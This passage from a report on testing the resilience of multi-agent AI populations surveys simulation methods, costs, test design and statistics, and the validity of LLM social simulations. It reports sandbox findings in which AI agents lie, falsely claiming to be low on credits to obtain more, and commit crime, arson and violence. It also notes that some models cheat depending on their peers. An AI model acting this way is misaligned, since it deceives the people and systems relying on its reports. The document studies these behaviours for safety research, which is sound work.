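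Timing is another difficulty. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event stops managing risk effectively when agents act autonomously, and want regulation to become active instead of reactive. For a trading rule, that would mean checking before deployment how a firm's agents and its competitors' agents respond together to a sudden fall in prices.

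## How is resilience tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

To check trading agents before deployment, a regulator would need a test that predicts how thousands of them behave together. The available substitutes for a real crisis range from a few equations to small artificial societies that run for weeks. More realistic substitutes usually take more resources to run, and it is harder to tell why they behaved as they did.

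### Seven methods

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | Which quantities matter and where a threshold lies | Whether real members follow the assumed rules |
| Agent-based models with fixed rules | What a set of rules leads to, over thousands of runs | Whether AI agents follow those rules |
| Simulations that query a language model for every action | How a particular model responds to others | Rare outcomes, because each run is expensive |
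| Simulations that reuse a model's stored responses | How large populations behave in a simple task | Anything that depends on open conversation |
| Sandboxes with tools and memory | Problems that build up over days | Which of many features caused the result |
| Experiments with people | Cause and effect in human groups | What thousands of people would do over months |
| Observation of live platforms | What happens with real users and real stakes | What would have happened otherwise |

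One reason researchers still use simple models is that simulations with language models can be expensive. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) calculate the cost of a modest simulation that queries a language model for every action. With 100 agents, 10 interactions per agent at each step and 100 steps, one run takes 100,000 queries. At June 2025 prices, that cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 with the cheapest model. The paper puts the cost with GPT-4.1 at half a million dollars, but at its own price of $100 per run, the total is $100,000.

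Flint and colleagues avoided most of this cost by asking the model each question only once and saving its word probabilities in a table. In a naming game with two words, a meeting has four possible outcomes, depending on which word each agent chooses, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. Simulations that used the table closely matched those with live models. Passaro and colleagues reused the tables in runs that could last 100,000 rounds, with 10,000 meetings in each round. At two choices per meeting, a run of that length involves two billion choices, which would cost around $100,000 in live queries even at the lowest price above.

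The method stops working once agents have more to remember. With ten words to choose from, a meeting has 100 possible outcomes, and five meetings allow more than ten billion possible memories. If agents write to each other in their own words, nobody can list them all.

In a sandbox, agents use tools, keep long-term memories and act for days in a shared world. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "game master", usually also a language model, decides what happens. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary program code to enforce the rules instead. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall, whatever reasons it gives for voting elsewhere. The world has more than 40 places and 120 tools. Each agent has a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Agents die if they run out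 of energy or if the others vote to remove them.

The researchers ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days, with the same rules and starting conditions but different models:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Stable self-government and no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime and conflict throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with all agents dead within four days |
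| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no coordination either |
| All four models | 3 | Crime rose quickly and then levelled off |

The worlds diverged clearly within the first week, which an hour-long test would have missed. But each row describes one representative run. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs went much the same way, though the exact numbers varied. The platform can stage shocks, such as phishing, sudden scarcity or infrastructure failure, but this comparison varied only the model. So we know some of these populations collapsed without a staged shock, but not how well the others would withstand an attack.

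Causes are also hard to identify in such a rich world. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in a world of their own and 0.4 percent in the mixed world, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and agents on the same model could behave very differently. Two of its Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded offences, while the third committed 3. Another run might well have produced a different rate for Grok.

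Live platforms pose a similar problem, because their owners often change several things at once, as Moltbook's did. A platform could instead give a new instruction file to a randomly chosen half of its agents. But those agents would influence the ones without the file, so it would be better to randomise whole communities that have little contact with each other.

### A test, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know how well a town's flour supply would hold up if AI agents did the purchasing for its forty bakeries. They could proceed like this:

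1. Name the function to preserve. Here it is the number of bakeries that can open each morning. The price of flour or the mill's profits could give a different verdict on the same event.
2. Choose the network. Use the town's real trading connections if possible, and compare them with an artificial network that has as many connections but spreads them more evenly.
3. Introduce agents at rising shares, such as 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of bakeries. The effects may not grow steadily, as Chen and colleagues found for agreement in mixed groups.
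4. Apply shocks. Close suppliers at random in some runs and the best-connected suppliers in others. In further runs, give all the agents the same faulty update.
5. Set a time limit in advance, and measure the loss and the recovery up to that point.
6. Run controls that separate the effect of the network from the effect of the agents' behaviour.
7. Repeat everything with new random networks and starting conditions.

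A smaller loss can be worse than a deeper one if it lasts longer. If 16 bakeries close for two days, the town loses 32 bakery-days. If only 8 close but take ten days to reopen, it loses 80.

Schweitzer and colleagues criticise tests that only remove members from a network, because such tests leave out what members do and what passes between them. In the flour test, bakeries should be free to look for another supplier, or the test will measure robustness but not adaptivity. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that recovery is hard to tell from ordinary change in an organisation that is constantly changing. Running the same simulated town without the shock gives a baseline for ordinary change. If a test is too short, slow failure can look like resilience. In many versions of Shymanski and colleagues' model, the old convention always fell eventually, but it would have looked safe in a short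 test.

Harm done in conversation is harder to count than events such as bakery closures. Akkil and colleagues had a language model look for deception, then checked its findings against records of credits, votes and actions. Of 28 suspected cases in the mixed world, they confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not check 9. Some of the model's false alarms were truthful reports of theft or arson. The same check found 18 cases in the Claude world, more than in any other, in which agents falsely claimed to be low on credits, typically to get more. A test that counted only crimes would have missed these lies and found nothing wrong in that world.

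For the controls, researchers can combine two networks with two kinds of buyer. Suppose the average losses, in bakery-days, turn out like this:

| | Buyers with simple rules | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Even network | 20 | 30 |
| Network with hubs | 35 | 80 |

Hubs add 15 lost days when buyers follow simple rules and 50 when buyers are AI agents, so neither the network nor the agents alone can explain the loss of 80 days. Perhaps the AI agents all turn to the best-connected supplier that is still open. Researchers could test this by capping how many new customers each supplier accepts.

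Four shares of agents, three shocks and these four combinations make 48 conditions, which at 200 runs each comes to 9,600 runs. Half of the runs use AI agents, and at the prices above those 4,800 would cost $24,000 with the cheapest model and $480,000 with GPT-4.1.

### How many runs are enough?

Passaro and colleagues also used 200 runs for each share of committed agents. If the convention falls in a fraction p of n runs, the 95 percent margin of error is about

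1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and 200 runs, the margin is 6.9 percentage points, so the true probability is probably between 43 and 57 percent. With five runs, the formula gives a margin of 44 points and is no longer reliable. If a convention fell in three of five runs, an exact calculation gives a range of 15 to 95 percent for the true probability. Even if it fell in all five, the true probability could be just under one half.

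An error of 7 percentage points in the estimated chance of success matters less when the threshold is sharp. If one more percentage point of committed agents raises the chance of success by 35 points, the error shifts the estimated critical mass by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.5 points if the chance rises by 2. Thresholds are usually sharper in large populations, where random variation averages out, so estimating the critical mass there takes fewer runs.

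Tests need many runs to detect rare collapses. Watts, for example, saw only one global cascade in 1,000 runs. A test with 200 runs would miss an event of that frequency 82 percent of the time, and it would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

A simulation needs repeated runs however many agents it has. The agents in a run influence one another, so even ten thousand of them provide only one observation of how the population behaves. Most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed relied on a single run.

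### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

The margin of error covers only chance, and the way researchers describe the agents can matter much more. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. The instructions always described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its score, and only their layout varied, between ordinary prose, a bulleted list and a table. Over 30 runs per layout, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. Running a single layout 200 times would have narrowed the margin of error without showing that the result depended on the layout.

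Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber on social media, where polarisation depended on which agents were hubs and how strongly like-minded agents connected with one another. This is less troubling, because a real network would probably respond to such changes too. The researchers want stricter checks for stronger claims. Someone exploring an idea should at least try more than one prompt, model and random starting point. Someone recommending a policy should also vary the agents' memory, the rules for interaction and the network.

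Sensitivity to the layout of instructions matters less when testing a particular product. A bank can test the exact instructions it will give its agents, and if layout has a large effect, the bank needs to know that. But it can't test instructions its competitors haven't written yet. The problem is worse when agents stand in for people, because putting instructions in a bulleted list doesn't correspond to anything about a real person.

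### Can AI agents stand in for people?

Markets and online communities will contain people as well as AI agents, so simulations of them need a way to represent the people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found in a March 2025 search, that used language models for this. In 15 of them, the only check was whether the behaviour looked plausible, and in some studies another language model judged that. The reviewers argue that a check has to fit the simulation's purpose. For example, a simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects its users should reproduce how people share posts, but it hardly matters whether the posts sound human. In one reviewed simulation of Reddit, early votes on a post influenced later votes more strongly among AI agents than they do among people.

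The review concludes that such simulations are too complicated to isolate a mechanism the way a good theoretical model does, and too poorly checked to count as data about the world. Larooij and Törnberg still see a use for them in trying out ideas early on. Only one person classified the studies in the review, and later work may be more careful.

A match with known human results can also mislead, because the model may have read about those results in training, a problem called data leakage. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), and Ashery and colleagues published a reply. Leakage can't easily explain Ashery's critical mass figures, which ranged from 2 to 67 percent, because a model repeating the human experiments should have produced a value near 25 percent. Leakage could still help explain why the agents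 settled on a shared word at all.

The method has a good record in simple experiments. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites one project that reproduced about 75 percent of 156 experiments in psychology and management, and another that reproduced eight of nine in operations management. These successes came mostly from tasks with clearly specified choices, and leakage is possible here too. It is unclear how well the models do in ambiguous situations, and most situations in a crisis are ambiguous.

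*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared AI agents with people who had earlier played the same repeated cooperation game on a network. Overall cooperation developed much as it had among people, but the individual agents followed different rules. People reacted to their neighbours differently after cooperating than after defecting, and the agents did not reproduce these patterns accurately. Replacing some agents with ones that chose at random brought the results closer to the human data in some respects.

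To test a remedy, a simulation must match how people respond to it, not just how often they cooperate overall. Some of Shirado and Christakis's bots raised cooperation by giving people a chance to cut ties with freeloaders. Simulated people who cooperate as often as real ones could still respond differently to that chance, so researchers relying on the simulation might choose the wrong bot.

Language-model agents also tend to be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less of it among agents than among people, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports the same concern. Too little variety can change a simulation's outcome. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 customers leaves a bank once a certain number of others have left, and that number is different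 for each customer, from 0 to 99. The first customer leaves unprompted, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have left. If every customer instead waits for 50 others, the average is almost the same but nobody leaves, so a simulation with uniform customers would miss the bank run.

People and AI agents may respond differently to the same network. Passaro and colleagues cite a naming-game experiment in which people settled on one name when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each had four neighbours in a random network. Their simulated AI agents nearly always agreed in both cases. The set-up could explain part of the difference, since the AI agents had only two words to choose from and up to 100,000 rounds.

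### From old models and small groups to millions of current agents

A test of how AI agents themselves behave can use the wrong agents, even though they don't need to resemble people. Passaro and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions because ten agents with 120 tools are expensive to run for 15 days. In Anthropic's experiments, newer and older Claude models ended the same conflict in very different ways, so a result can go out of date with the next release. Testing agents in isolation can also mislead, because some models cheat more or less often depending on their peers.

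One possible solution is distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers could then run thousands of agents on the small model, which is cheaper, and compare a sample of their choices with the large model's. But a sample of a few hundred choices would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand cases, and cascades may start from such rare behaviour.

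Test results can also depend on the number of agents. Two findings are encouraging for simple tasks. Flint and colleagues derived equations for an infinite well-mixed population, and their simulations matched the equations above a certain size, so a million agents should behave much like ten thousand. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found that the same type of curve described agents' choices at every group size from 20 to 500. But the size at which outcomes stop changing differs so much between models and words that researchers can't assume they have reached it. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations on a regular network, "he" always beat "she" among 100,000 GPT-4o agents, but it won 95 percent of runs with 10,000 agents and only 71 percent with 1,000. They measured critical mass only with 10,000 agents, so we don't know whether it would shift in the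 same way.

The network itself can also change as it grows. In the hub networks of Passaro and colleagues, no agent can have more connections than the square root of the population, which is 100 for 10,000 agents and 1,000 for a million. By a rough calculation, the larger hubs would cut the epidemic threshold to about a third of its value in the smaller network, even if every agent behaved as before.

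### What funders want from testbeds

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (11 June 2026) announced up to $10 million for research on large populations of AI agents. The funders are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to name the winners in the autumn.

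The detailed call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes the shortage of realistic and repeatable test environments as a bottleneck for the field. The funders want testbeds that are:

- scalable to a realistic number of agents and variety of tools
- faithful to how the most advanced agents behave
- externally valid, with a principled account of when to trust their conclusions and when not to
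- secure enough to study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out
- reproducible, so that researchers can compare methods

These demands conflict. Advanced agents are expensive, which limits scale, so the call suggests distilled models as one line of work. Realism can also make a test harder to repeat, as in Emergence World, where agents read live news. Researchers can switch off the news, but they still can't repeat the test exactly if a company retires the model they used.

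External validity is probably the hardest demand to meet. Schmidt Sciences suggests using data from real deployments, and past changes to live platforms could provide it. Researchers could run a testbed with Moltbook's instruction file from before the redesign, then with the one from after, and see whether activity falls about as much as it did on the platform. If it does, they have some reason to trust the testbed's predictions about the next redesign, though not about a financial panic.

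### What toy systems are still good for

The funders exclude "toy systems", meaning work that doesn't involve the most advanced agents in realistic conditions. Simple auctions and repeated games with a few fixed moves don't qualify unless applicants have a credible method for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory. The funders acknowledge that such games have brought progress but say they have important limitations. In the call's section on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, they ask how collective abilities and instability vary with population size, variety and network structure. Toy systems have partly answered that question for populations with simple members, but the funders want the answer for agents that people actually use.

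That rule is sensible for spending $10 million, but it would be a poor way to choose evidence. One counterexample from a toy system can refute a general claim, as the model of ten banks does for the claim that spreading debts always makes banks safer. Toy systems also take so little compute that researchers can run them thousands of times, which can reveal rare collapses. They can also expose errors in larger simulations. Larooij and Törnberg note that some published findings from older agent-based models turned out to be the result of software bugs. If researchers fill a sandbox with simple agents that pass on a fault at random, the fault should die out or persist roughly as the epidemic formula predicts. If it doesn't, they should look for a bug before they add language models.

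Toy systems can mislead when their simplifications affect the result. Kohli's simplified theory, for instance, implied the wrong remedy for agents with volatility targets. But even an uncertain prediction can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. Passaro and colleagues' results suggest that committing 8 percent of agents would typically overturn a convention if those agents were at hubs, but not if they were placed at random. To check this in a sandbox with tools and memory, researchers could run each placement 200 times and compare how often the convention falls, which takes 400 runs instead of 4,800. If both placements overturned the convention equally often, something that the naming game leaves out would have changed the result, and operators would have less reason to concentrate their defences on hubs.
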